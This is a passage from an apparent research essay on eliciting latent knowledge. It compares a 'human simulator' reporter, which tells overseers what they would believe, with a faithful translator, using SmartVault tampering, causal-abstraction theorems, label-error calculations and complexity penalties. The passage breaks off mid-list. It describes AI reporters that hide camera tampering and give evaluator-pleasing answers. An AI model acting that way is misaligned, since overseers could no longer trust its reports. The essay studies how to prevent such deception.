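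In the worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

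Bisimulation rules out m because m gets the effect of a theft wrong. The simulator also does badly on the four states, because it merges three of them and no return map can separate them again. But when the predictor's model is much richer than the human's, a faithful translator also loses information, because it discards whatever people have no concept for. Both maps would then score poorly, and the faithful one might not score better.

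de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models. It also assumes that both models use the same actions and observations. In the SmartVault the shared actions are commands to the actuators. The predictor takes these as input, so anyone can obtain its side of the comparison by changing the commands, which partly removes Christiano's difficulty with f′. But now the human side is missing, because people do not know what an intricate series of commands does. For changes described in words, people have f and lack f′, while for intricate commands it is the other way round.

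After an intricate plan, the owner could add a simple command whose effect people understand, such as restarting the camera. If the restart ends the recording, the predictor will forecast an empty pedestal, and a simulator that had reported REAL will then contradict that report. This only works against tampering that some simple command would expose.

### Interventions inside the network

All of these tests take the predictor's states as given and check how they are related. Researchers can also alter the state of a real network. If some part of the network represents the diamond, changing that part should change the forecast in the way the human's model implies. This test rules out maps that rely on a correlate of the diamond that the network never uses.

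*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts how Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made a related argument, that implementing a computation is trivial on a naive account of what it is to carry one out. Philosophers commonly assumed that such causal and counterfactual requirements would block this argument.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm, does not rule out made-up translations if the researcher can choose any reversible map. The map rewrites the activations in each layer as a new list of numbers, and the researcher assigns some of these numbers to each variable of the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies the numbers for one variable from the second run into the first, and compares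 the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of matching outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
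4. The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these, every algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it, with perfect accuracy under all swaps of this kind.

The proof constructs the map using the fact that ordinary inputs can produce only countably many settings of a layer, while a single real number can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore encode the entire setting in each of the new numbers, so any one of them can stand for any variable in the algorithm. Swaps combine numbers from different runs, and many of these combinations never arise from an ordinary input. The map sends each such combination to an unused setting from which the network happens to produce the same output as the algorithm, and the third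 assumption ensures that such a setting exists. The network therefore passes the test because the map already contains the algorithm's answers.

This proves only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found that they could often learn one through training. In one of their tasks, a language model reads a sentence in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name the other person. The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random parameters. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly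 at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to matching it this well only once the model was fully trained.

A smaller network had to judge whether the items in one pair had the same relation, equal or unequal, as the items in another. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even before this network was trained. These results go further than the theorem, since untrained networks do not satisfy its fifth assumption. That matters for ELK, where the theorem does not strictly cover translation between the predictor and a human's model because the human's model forecasts the video less accurately.

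Not every made-up map was easy to learn. For one equality-task algorithm, which copied the first item, the map's accuracy stayed near 50%. The map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but stayed below 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million, which suggests that it lacked the capacity for the bizarre function in the proof. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the maps that the theorem needs as gerrymandered and complex, so a complexity penalty might exclude them.

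Restricting the maps to linear ones is the usual precaution, but it does not always work. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features that together behave like the variable the researcher was looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotation maps, which are more restricted, avoid some of this but fail to find meaningful variables in tasks that need more flexible maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

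The human simulator can pass intervention tests without such tricks. Suppose the owner copies the part of the state that the simulator reads from an episode with an obvious theft into one where the diamond is safe. The simulator reads the forecast video, so the forecast changes to an empty pedestal, as the human's model implies for a theft in front of a working camera. To expose the simulator, the owner would have to alter the diamond while leaving a hidden recording in place. This would require knowing which activations to alter, which is again Christiano's missing f′.

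### New cases and the history of a concept

Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues gives the best evidence for telling a real map from a made-up one. They tested the maps on sentences with names that had not appeared when the maps were trained. On the 410-million-parameter model with random parameters, none of the maps they tried still worked. On the trained model, non-linear maps still matched the algorithm perfectly and linear ones did fairly well. Only a map that had found something in the network, rather than memorised its answers, could extend to new people.

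This is encouraging for the problem of scrambled dictionaries, but it does not help against the human simulator, which has not memorised anything. People can draw conclusions from a video they have never seen, and a reporter that copies their reasoning will generalise just as well.

The logician suggests using evidence other than the answers. Specialists in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a network do, could explain chunks of the predictor, and the reporter could learn from their explanations. They could also follow the predictor through its training and note when each concept appears. If the next batch of data is full of cats, a new component that responds to them is probably a cat detector. A word's history also helps determine what it refers to in human languages. A reporter trained this way would repeat any systematic mistakes the specialists made, and the logician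 concedes that their methods need much more development before anyone could try it.

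## Why correct labels do not single out the faithful translator

The human simulator passes most tests of how a reporter relates to the predictor, so the natural way to rule it out is to find episodes that it would get wrong. Ordinary labels cannot provide them, because the simulator and the faithful translator have the same loss on every episode that people judge correctly, no matter how many are added. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator is in some sense the correct model of the data, since a person produced the labels.

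A label can separate the two reporters only if it is right about an episode that would fool a person watching. Whoever supplies it must therefore know something the watcher does not. Christiano and colleagues try several ways of arranging this, and each time they find a bad reporter that the method fails to rule out.

### A person who sets the traps

A trusted person could operate the SmartVault's actuators, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. A watcher who suspects tampering thinks of three others, checks them, and decides that the diamond is safe. The operator knows the diamond is gone and labels the episode accordingly. The faithful translator's answer matches this label, but the answer of a reporter that simulates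 the watcher does not.

The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons within the human's world model, but more thoroughly than any person would. It considers all hundred vulnerabilities and finds the one that the operator used. No reporter could do this perfectly, since an operator could encrypt a message that would take impossibly long to recover. But the bad reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, it has presumably detected the operator's trick, and the reporter can detect it too. If the predictor has missed the trick, the faithful translator also answers wrongly. So no training episode favours the faithful translator, provided the bad reporter has enough compute for this much inference.

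The two reporters give different answers when an attack relies on something missing from the human model. For example, transistors might corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the relevant physics. The bad reporter won't find this attack, however carefully it reasons within the human model. The operator could not have demonstrated it on purpose either. An operator who triggered it by accident would be as surprised as the watcher and would label the episode wrongly.

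### Assistants that do science

AI assistants could teach the operator the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues have in mind methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which divide a hard task into smaller ones until a person can judge each piece. They assume that these methods work, though they may not, and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they discover. The operator can then use the new knowledge about transistors to build an attack and label it correctly. A reporter that uses only the original human model gets that episode wrong.

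The problem here is that the assistants may need more computation than the predictor to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent gave the predictor that knowledge because it improved the predictor's forecasts, while the assistants have to reach it through steps that people can follow, such as arguments and experiments. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could well take much more computation to train.

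A solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, so the assistants may run out of computation before they catch up with the predictor. The bad reporter that remains then does its best inference in the best world model that people could have learned within that limit. As far as anyone can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it misses attacks that depend on anything beyond that model.

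AlphaFold is only an illustration, since nobody has measured either quantity. Christiano and colleagues concede that someone might show that people with assistants can learn whatever gradient descent can. Under the worst-case standard, the breaker does not have to prove that they cannot.

### Searching for a better human model

If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science does, people could use it to improve their own world model. This proposal is called imitative generalization, and it works roughly as follows:

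1. Define a space of possible changes to the human's world model.
2. Train a function that takes a proposed change and returns the predictions people would make, with AI help, after adopting it.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable.

People would adopt the winning change, operate the SmartVault with their new understanding, and label the results. In the best case, the search finds everything the predictor's training would have found for the same money. A reporter limited to what science could teach would then give wrong answers on some labelled episodes.

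Christiano and colleagues hope that such a change would add facts about transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. But the model that predicts best may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. Or it might keep the familiar words and change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such a model could predict videos very well, but it is unclear how they would use it to label anything else.

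Ontology mismatch matters to the argument only because it can prevent people from producing the labels that would break the tie between the two reporters. It is not the reason they tie on the existing labels.

Christiano and colleagues think progress is still possible. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program and a renderer that turns its output into video of people walking and talking. Discovering the program's rules from inside the simulation might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program running in front of us, we might work out within a few years which parts correspond to people and chairs. The right correspondence might then be obvious.

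They are not satisfied with this hope, because they want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model they might receive. Without one, people still face the original problem of how to get answers about diamonds from an unfamiliar model that predicts well.

### A general impossibility theorem

These counterexamples show that particular ways of collecting data fail. Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove a more general result. Such a diagram is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward that training maximises. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides.

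One of their examples is an AI system that judges whether computer code is correct. The relevant variables are:

- Y, whether the code really is correct
- D, the system's answer
- E, the evaluator's best guess about Y, here the verdict of a human engineer
- U, the reward for the answer, which depends on E because nobody can reward the truth directly.

The engineer judges ordinary code reliably but overlooks subtle faults in code designed to mislead. Moving from ordinary to misleading code is a change of distribution, meaning that some variables in the diagram get new probabilities. Developers can train on a set S that contains only some of the distributions the system might encounter.

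Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that takes any distribution and returns a policy, a way of choosing answers from observations. An agent is robustly capable if, for every distribution, the policy it returns has the highest possible expected reward. Suppose a weather system's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while someone checks the system's answers against another station. A robustly capable system would stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from temperature and rainfall.

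For the theorem, an agent has to be robustly capable only on S. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator never makes a mistake on the distributions in S.
3. The evaluator does make a mistake on some distribution outside S.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S.

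Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. "Indifferent" means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any of the agents in question.

The proof compares two possible rewards:

U(D) = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the agent observes, and 0 otherwise

Ũ(D) = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

The evaluator is always right on S, so U and Ũ favour exactly the same policies there. An agent with a correct model of its environment could maximise Ũ on every distribution, including those outside S. Its policies on S would also be the best ones for U, so it would be robustly capable there and training may produce it. On some distribution outside S, the evaluator's best guess differs from the most probable value of Y. The agent would give the evaluator's guess there even though its own model favours another answer,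 so it would be dishonest and not just mistaken.

In the proof, the agent's model and the real environment share all their variables, so nothing has to be translated. A faithful translator would only have to look up the variable that the question names and report its most probable value, yet correct labels still do not single out that translator. Evidence that AI systems share human concepts would therefore not show that labelled data is enough.

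Friedl and colleagues also show that, in a broad class of environments, a capable enough agent's best guess about Y is always true if its observations are enough to settle Y with certainty. Rewarding true answers then amounts to rewarding honest ones. But it is unclear what an agent trained this way will do when nobody can check its answers.

### What the theorem leaves open

The conclusion follows mostly from the fourth condition. If training might return any agent that performs perfectly on S, and an evaluation simulator is such an agent, then training might return the simulator. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

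In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues say more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce honesty. This follows if the choice among equally successful agents also depends only on their behaviour. But the result of gradient descent also depends on the starting parameters and on which solutions are easier to reach from them, so it might reliably produce an honest agent, or reliably produce a simulator. Without knowing which it tends to produce, developers have no guarantee of honesty, even though the method may not be at fault.

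Developers could also try to favour the faithful translator. Two reporters that give the same answers on S may differ in length, running time, or which of the predictor's variables they read. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes for several proposals that use these differences, including a penalty for depending on too many parts of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues think some information beyond behaviour is probably necessary, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. A strategy that used such information successfully would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply to it.

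Better instruments would also help by making latent variables observable, as Galle's telescope did for Neptune. This would enlarge S, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about. The theorem applies even if the evaluator goes wrong on only one distribution.

### Extending the labels a little at a time

If a reporter is right about cases slightly harder than those people can label, developers could add its answers to the training data, train again, and repeat. A group of researchers has used this idea to argue against automatic translation. They think it leads to an absurd conclusion, which suggests that no method can guarantee even the first small step.

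They consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and an easy set of cases in which people always answer correctly. An automated ontology identifier takes answers from the easy set, together with a predictor that computes something useful for the question. It has to produce a reporter that meets two requirements:

- Safety: if the reporter answers yes, the true answer is yes, although it may wrongly answer no.
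- Generalisation: the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Let B₀ be the set of cases that people already know to be yes, and B₁ the set of cases to which the reporter answers yes. Neither set contains mistakes, so their union B₀ ∪ B₁ contains none either. The union is also larger than B₀, so it can supply labels for the next round. If developers can find another useful predictor whenever some case remains outside the easy set, the process can continue until it covers every case.

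The researchers find this hard to believe, because people revise their concepts when they meet unfamiliar cases, and how they revise them depends on what they want. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. They could sensibly have classified the pilot in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A reporter that extended such concepts correctly to every possible case would have to know people's purposes, but its training data contain only answers to factual questions. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

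One critic points out that a reporter can keep improving forever without ever covering every case. Suppose the task is to recognise essays about astrology, and the easy set contains simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. A reporter could learn to ignore one blank space at the end of an essay, then two, then three. Each round would add essays slightly over the limit, yet after infinitely many rounds the reporter would have learned only to ignore trailing spaces. The researchers accept this objection and suggest requiring each round to solve some fraction of the remaining cases, which is a much stronger requirement.

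Another objection is that repeated rounds cannot create evidence. Anything the reporter can safely conclude in the fiftieth round must already follow from the original labels and whatever else it could learn from. The researchers agree, but reply that the rounds might just be steps in one long calculation, and that the open question is how much the original labels imply.

Others object that ELK concerns only narrow questions, so a reporter may refuse to answer the puzzling cases. The researchers reply that recognising a puzzling case can itself depend on people's values. If surgery turned every molecule in a pet dog into its mirror image, the dog would look healthy but would starve, because it could not digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would not matter to its owner. A reporter would need to know why people care about each in order to refuse the question about the dog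 but answer the one about the diamond. This is a fair worry about the question "Is the dog healthy?", but it matters less for the SmartVault if the planner can choose plans where the answer is clear, such as leaving the diamond where it is.

The most useful objection does not need the repeated rounds. Suppose two possible worlds agree on every label and on everything else available in training, but differ on one unlabelled case. No method can answer that case correctly in both worlds, so a method that guarantees safety must answer no. This argument is simpler than Friedl and colleagues' proof and reaches much the same conclusion. The researchers object that it would equally show that a classifier cannot learn to tell cats from dogs, which classifiers plainly do, but those classifiers come with no guarantee. The argument rules out certainty but not training that usually works. Such a pair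 of worlds is also harder to construct if training can inspect the predictor, because both worlds would then have to produce the same predictor.

Rare errors would also ruin the scheme. One critic imagines 20 on/off switches with about a million possible states, half of them safe. If each round adds one safe state and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of error, covering all the safe states would take about 524,000 rounds and produce about 512 errors. The chance of no errors would be less than 1 in 10²²². Developers could accept only answers on which several reporters agree, but this helps little if the reporters make the same mistakes.

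### When some labels are wrong

The faithful translator can at best match the human simulator's loss on labels like these. If the people who supply the labels make a systematic mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the faithful translator does not, so the simulator has the lower loss.

Friedl and colleagues also have a theorem about evaluators who make mistakes. They call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An evaluator who always overlooks a certain kind of tampering makes learnable mistakes, but one who presses the wrong button at random one time in ten does not, because the true answer is still the most likely verdict. In a broad class of environments, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The theorem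 therefore shows that training will go wrong if it succeeds by its own standard, whereas with perfect labels it shows only that training may go wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much the mistakes could matter. Suppose there are a billion yes-or-no labels, one in a million of them is wrong, and a reporter's loss on each label is the number of bits

−log₂(probability the reporter gave to that label)

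An honest reporter whose confidence matches the error rate gives its own answers a probability of 99.9999%. It loses about 20 bits on each of the 1,000 wrong labels, and a further 1,400 bits in total on the correct ones because it is never quite certain. A human simulator that foresees every mistake loses nothing. The honest reporter's total loss falls quickly as the labels improve:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels in a billion | Bits lost on each wrong label | Total bits lost |
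|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 19.9 | 21,400 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 23.3 | 2,470 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 26.6 | 280 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 29.9 | 31 |

If a training method simply added this loss to the length of the reporter's program, then with the figures in the first row it would select the simulator even if the simulator's program were 21,000 bits longer than the faithful translator's. The figures assume that the simulator can predict every mistake. If the mistakes are random, it can't predict them and gains no advantage from them.

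Christiano and colleagues note that some writers consider such mistakes the main obstacle to learning a faithful translator. Christiano and colleagues themselves think the tie is more fundamental, because perfect labels would not remove it. They also propose several ways to handle imperfect labels.

One remedy is to stop requiring the reporter to match human answers exactly. The trainer gives each answer a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and 0 otherwise. Arbitrary choices of wording no longer favour the simulator. This is less helpful when the answers are probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance was not unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues would avoid this problem by having the reporter answer questions about one specific history, drawn from those to which the predictor assigns high probability given the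 whole video.

Confident mistakes would remain, so Christiano and colleagues would also train an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong. The critic can leave people undecided about many episodes, as long as there are enough others that people are almost never wrong about. The researchers mention an error rate of one in a billion, and say that this level of confidence "does not seem extraordinary" with such help. They offer no measurements, and that error rate is a very demanding standard for human judgment. They recognise that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might make people doubt anything, and they hope that methods like debate would prevent this.

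Using fewer labels would make the standard easier to meet. If 10,000 labels were enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. But some ways of learning from less data might favour the human simulator. For example, letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor could speed up learning, but it could also let the simulator reuse the predictor's model of how people behave, which is probably already good. The honest reporter may also need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complex compared with the predictor.

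The remaining proposal is to find the harmful labels and recheck or discard them. Developers could do this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. They could take situations in which the honest reporter and the simulator would disagree, and look for the few labels that push the reporter being trained towards the simulator's answers. Removing these labels helps only if training would otherwise favour the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to find a training method that favours it first, since such a method would automatically tolerate some mistakes. In the calculation above, a 10,000-bit advantage for the honest reporter would outweigh 100 predictable mistakes in a billion labels, but not 1,000.

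## The argument that a faithful translator grows more complex than a simulated human

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, developers can still try to separate them by length. A human simulator has to contain the human's whole world model, meaning every variable, the relations among them, a method of inference, and a way to predict what the camera would show. A faithful translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept. It doesn't need a rule that diamonds stay where people leave them, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond went. Christiano and colleagues therefore start from the hope that the translator is simpler.

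Training could exploit this with a complexity penalty. It would minimise

loss on the labelled questions + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since both reporters have the same loss on correct labels, even a small λ favours the simpler one. Christiano and colleagues sketch a version that measures complexity by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. Two common techniques have a similar effect: early stopping, which ends training before the network fits its data as closely as it could, and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. Christiano and colleagues leave the choice open because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all of them.

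### The argument in four premises

1. The human simulator's description length depends only on the human's world model.
2. The faithful translator's description length can grow with the predictor, because more complicated functions may link the predictor's variables to human concepts.
3. Nobody knows of an upper limit on that growth.
4. When two reporters have the same loss, a complexity penalty selects the one with the shorter description.

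ARC concludes that for a large enough predictor, the penalty will select the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this growth in complexity with a predictor that models the world with low-level physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, finding the people is fairly easy. If it works with molecules, then atoms, then fields, the reporter has to do more translation at each step to get from the predictor's variables to the human idea of a person. The human simulator doesn't become more complex, because it starts from the video.

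The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. No limit on the translator's complexity is known, but one may exist, and it could be below the length of the human simulator. So the argument shows that translation could be more complex than simulation, but not that it will be. Under the worst-case standard, that possibility is enough to reject the complexity penalty as a solution. Judging what will happen with a real predictor requires knowing how plausible the growth is.

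### The cost of the map and the cost of the human model

Christiano compared the two reporters in June 2021, using the world models W and W′ and the map c. On the simplest count, a human simulator needs both world models and a faithful translator needs both plus c, so the translator is always more complex. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week of work with Christiano and has since been superseded by ARC's report, argues similarly that the system needs its own world model to make good predictions and the human one because people phrase their questions in its terms. Getting from one to the other through the observations, as the human simulator does, then takes very few extra bits.

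This count may be unfair to the translator, since c might save some of the bits it costs. Christiano had already worked out a method along these lines for a related problem, in which a reporter finds the predictor's own model of people and reads off what they would say. In an illustration with made-up figures, the predictor takes N bits, where N is a trillion, honest translation takes 10,000 bits, and pointing to the predictor's model of people takes 1,000. The method specifies both ways of answering but at first leaves out the facts about people. It then fills in those facts so that people's answers agree with the honest ones on the labelled data. If only one in 2^10,000 ways of filling them in would pass, the requirement saves 10,000 bits:

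N + 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000

This equals the cost of the imitating reporter alone. The translation has paid for itself, but it has only achieved a tie.

When the predictor has an alien world model, the tie may break in favour of the simulator. The simulator has to specify W, but it can save bits too, because W and W′ describe the same world and should give roughly the same forecasts in the situations used for training. The comparison then comes down to

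the cost of c, against the cost of W given that W is consistent with W′

The translator c and the predictor's world model W′ mostly determine the human world model W, since translating all of the predictor's histories gives a set of human histories with probabilities. Choosing c at random is therefore a roundabout way of choosing a human world model at random. Christiano suspected that this is less likely to produce the right model than choosing a simple world model directly. People may arrive at their world models by something like a search for simple models that predict well. If so, the direct choice is close to ideal, and there is no particular reason to expect a randomly chosen c to do as well.

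A standard inequality makes the relation more exact. Let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Then, up to a small correction,

K(W | W′) ≤ K(c | W′) + K(W | W′, c)

The last term is the complexity of whatever the human believes that does not follow from translating the predictor's model, which is largely ignorance and error. With perfect compression, a human simulator can therefore exceed the faithful translator's complexity by little more than the information needed to describe those errors and the inference procedure. This weakens the original hope, because the simulator too could recover most of what people know about diamonds from the predictor instead of storing it all. Such a program would probably be very slow, but a pure complexity penalty ignores speed.

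Christiano called the argument for this comparison shaky. It was unclear how to define consistency between the two models, or whether any training method could take full advantage of it. The map c might also turn out to be simple, or its complexity might be offset by how much it narrows down W. He advised working through specific examples before relying on the abstract story.

### Where the lengths cross

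Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits and the translator needs n bits to locate each of 1,000 concepts. This simulator stores the full human model and reuses no part of the predictor.

| Bits per concept (n) | Translator's length | Simulator's length | Complexity penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 500 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
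| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |
| 20,000 | 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

The lengths cross at n = 1,000. Whether n would get that high for a real predictor depends much more on how the predictor represents each concept than on its size alone. If every concept corresponds to a single variable, the translator only needs that variable's address. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, an address takes about 43 bits. For addresses to reach 1,000 bits, the predictor would need 2^1,000 variables, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

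The translator becomes more complex if the predictor scatters each concept over many variables in a way that no short rule captures. At 43 bits per address, listing just 24 variables takes more than 1,000 bits, and the translator must also specify how to combine them. A larger predictor has more room to scatter concepts this way, but it won't necessarily do so.

### Cells, counts and spaceships

ARC's Game of Life example is detailed enough to compare the two lengths. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor encodes these rules, assigns probabilities to complete histories of the board, and forecasts from the histories that fit what the humans have observed so far.

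The humans' counts cover blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. From these counts they infer objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active regions, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active regions, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active regions, on 3% of steps |
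| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active regions, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active regions, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2 | Active regions, on 0.1% of steps |

Object D is what Game of Life enthusiasts call a glider. "Active" and "stable" are catch-all categories for anything the humans find confusing.

Every question is about the probability that a given object is at a given place and time. The faithful translator looks up the object in a table of cell patterns and adds up the probabilities of all the board histories in which that pattern appears at that place and time. The human simulator uses the block counts to report the probability that a human would give.

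Christiano and colleagues assume that short programs can count cells and check whether a board contains a given pattern. That leaves the translator's table of patterns to compare with the human's rules about objects. As the objects get larger, the table grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human's rules grow more slowly. A glider fits in a 3 by 3 square, so 9 bits can record which cells are alive, and the human needs 3 bits to record that it has 5 live cells. For a spaceship in a 1,000 by 1,000 square, the translator may need a million bits to record the pattern. The human needs about 20 bits for the number of live cells, and the rule that the spaceship moves diagonally is no longer than the glider's.

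Christiano and colleagues conclude that if the objects are large enough, the table may be more complex than the whole of human inference. But a table entry can be shorter than the pattern it describes if the pattern has regularities. For example, a spaceship made of a thousand copies of one small part has a much shorter description.

A translator can define some concepts without a pattern. For example, it can define a stable object as a group of cells, of any size, that stays the same from one step to the next. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, the humans have concepts only for still life, gliders, and "soup", which seems to change randomly. They see a board of 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells as an image of 1,000 by 1,000 counts, each covering 10¹⁴ cells. The definitions of still life and gliders stay short however coarse the image becomes.

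The human simulator can still go badly wrong in that version. The humans build thick walls of still life to protect a glider, and an adversary turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own number of live cells. The counts stay constant, so the humans and the simulator both conclude that the wall is intact. A faithful translator would report soup, using a short rule. The human simulator is therefore dangerous even where faithful translation is simple, and a complexity penalty might well help there. The example in ARC's report shows that the penalty can fail, but that example depends on humans having names for particular patterns that are very large and irregular.

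### How plausible the premises are

A human simulator's length depends only on the human model, but that model may grow with the predictor. Someone objected to ARC that the humans in question have learned as much as they can from AI assistants. A bigger predictor means a bigger training budget, which allows better assistants, so the humans learn more and a simulator has more to imitate. A co-author of ARC's report agreed that this applies to some extent, but suggested that there may be a limit to the complexity of what people can find out by doing science, whatever their budget. The assistants would also probably share most of their parameters with the predictor, so they might not add much complexity beyond the predictor's own. The co-author did not hold a strong view on this.

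The translator's growth is harder to assess. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example with layers of physics is not very realistic and that it cannot go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. The layers may also add less to the translator's length than they seem to. A translator can move in steps from fields to atoms to molecules to rigid bodies, so its length is at most the sum of the lengths of these steps. The same account of how atoms make up solid objects applies to chairs, diamonds and people, so the translator needs to include it only once, not once per concept.

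Christiano and colleagues reply that other kinds of mismatch could also complicate translation. They do not work out an example, but they point to existing deep learning models, whose inner workings already look complex enough that translating them might take a very long program. This worry about messy predictors is reasonable but much less definite than the physics example, since nobody has shown that the mess makes human concepts hard to find.

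The translator can grow slowly and still become more complex than the simulated human. Christiano gives the example of a translator only 0.1% as complex as the predictor, which becomes arbitrarily complex as the predictor does. With the invented numbers above, it would be as long as the simulator once the predictor reached a billion bits. A limit on the translator's length that depends on the predictor's length would not settle the matter, because the comparison is between the translator and the human model.

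Asking fewer questions helps more. Developers could train a reporter that answers only whether the diamond is in the room. A translator for this question needs only a few concepts, while a human simulator may still need most of the human's world model, because any part of it could be relevant to interpreting the video. If the translator needs only one concept, the crossing point in the example moves from 1,000 bits per concept to 1,000,000, enough to specify the addresses of about 23,000 scattered variables. Christiano and colleagues note that a trusted answer to even one question would give developers some leverage. They could then train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow one.

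ARC maintains that even a single concept could become too complex to translate if the predictor is large enough. That conclusion follows if the complexity of each concept can grow without limit, but the single-question reporter fails only if the mismatch is far more extreme. This gives developers a practical reason to keep the questions few and specific.

Real penalties also differ from description length. The sum of the squares of a network's parameters, for example, is not the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. A network with large parameters may follow a simpler rule than one with small parameters. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of squares as a stand-in and say that it is probably not the most realistic choice. Description length predicts the outcome of training only to the extent that the penalty tracks it.

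When the Alignment Research Center asked for proposals, it told entrants to assume a difficult case in which the translation could be arbitrarily complex and the human's Bayes net could be arbitrarily simpler than the predictor's. It allowed entrants to argue that these conditions were impossible or contradicted each other, and said that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

### Making the translator describe the predictor

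A long translator might be worth its length if it also helped to describe the predictor. For example, a translator may determine whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. This check makes sense only if those variables have the right meaning, so many small changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. A human simulator, by contrast, works equally well with any predictor that represents the video and the actions in the same way.

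Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. This specificity penalty adds a term such as

log(number of predictors that the reporter works with)

to the ordinary complexity penalty. If a reporter works with only one in every 2^k possible predictors, then knowing the reporter provides k bits of information about the predictor. Its parameters do "double duty", as Christiano and colleagues put it, because they define the reporter and help to define the predictor as well. The total length of the predictor and the translator might then be less than that of the predictor and the simulator, even if the translator is much longer than the simulator.

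Nobody can count all the possible predictors, so the proposed algorithm searches for one:

1. Start from the real predictor.
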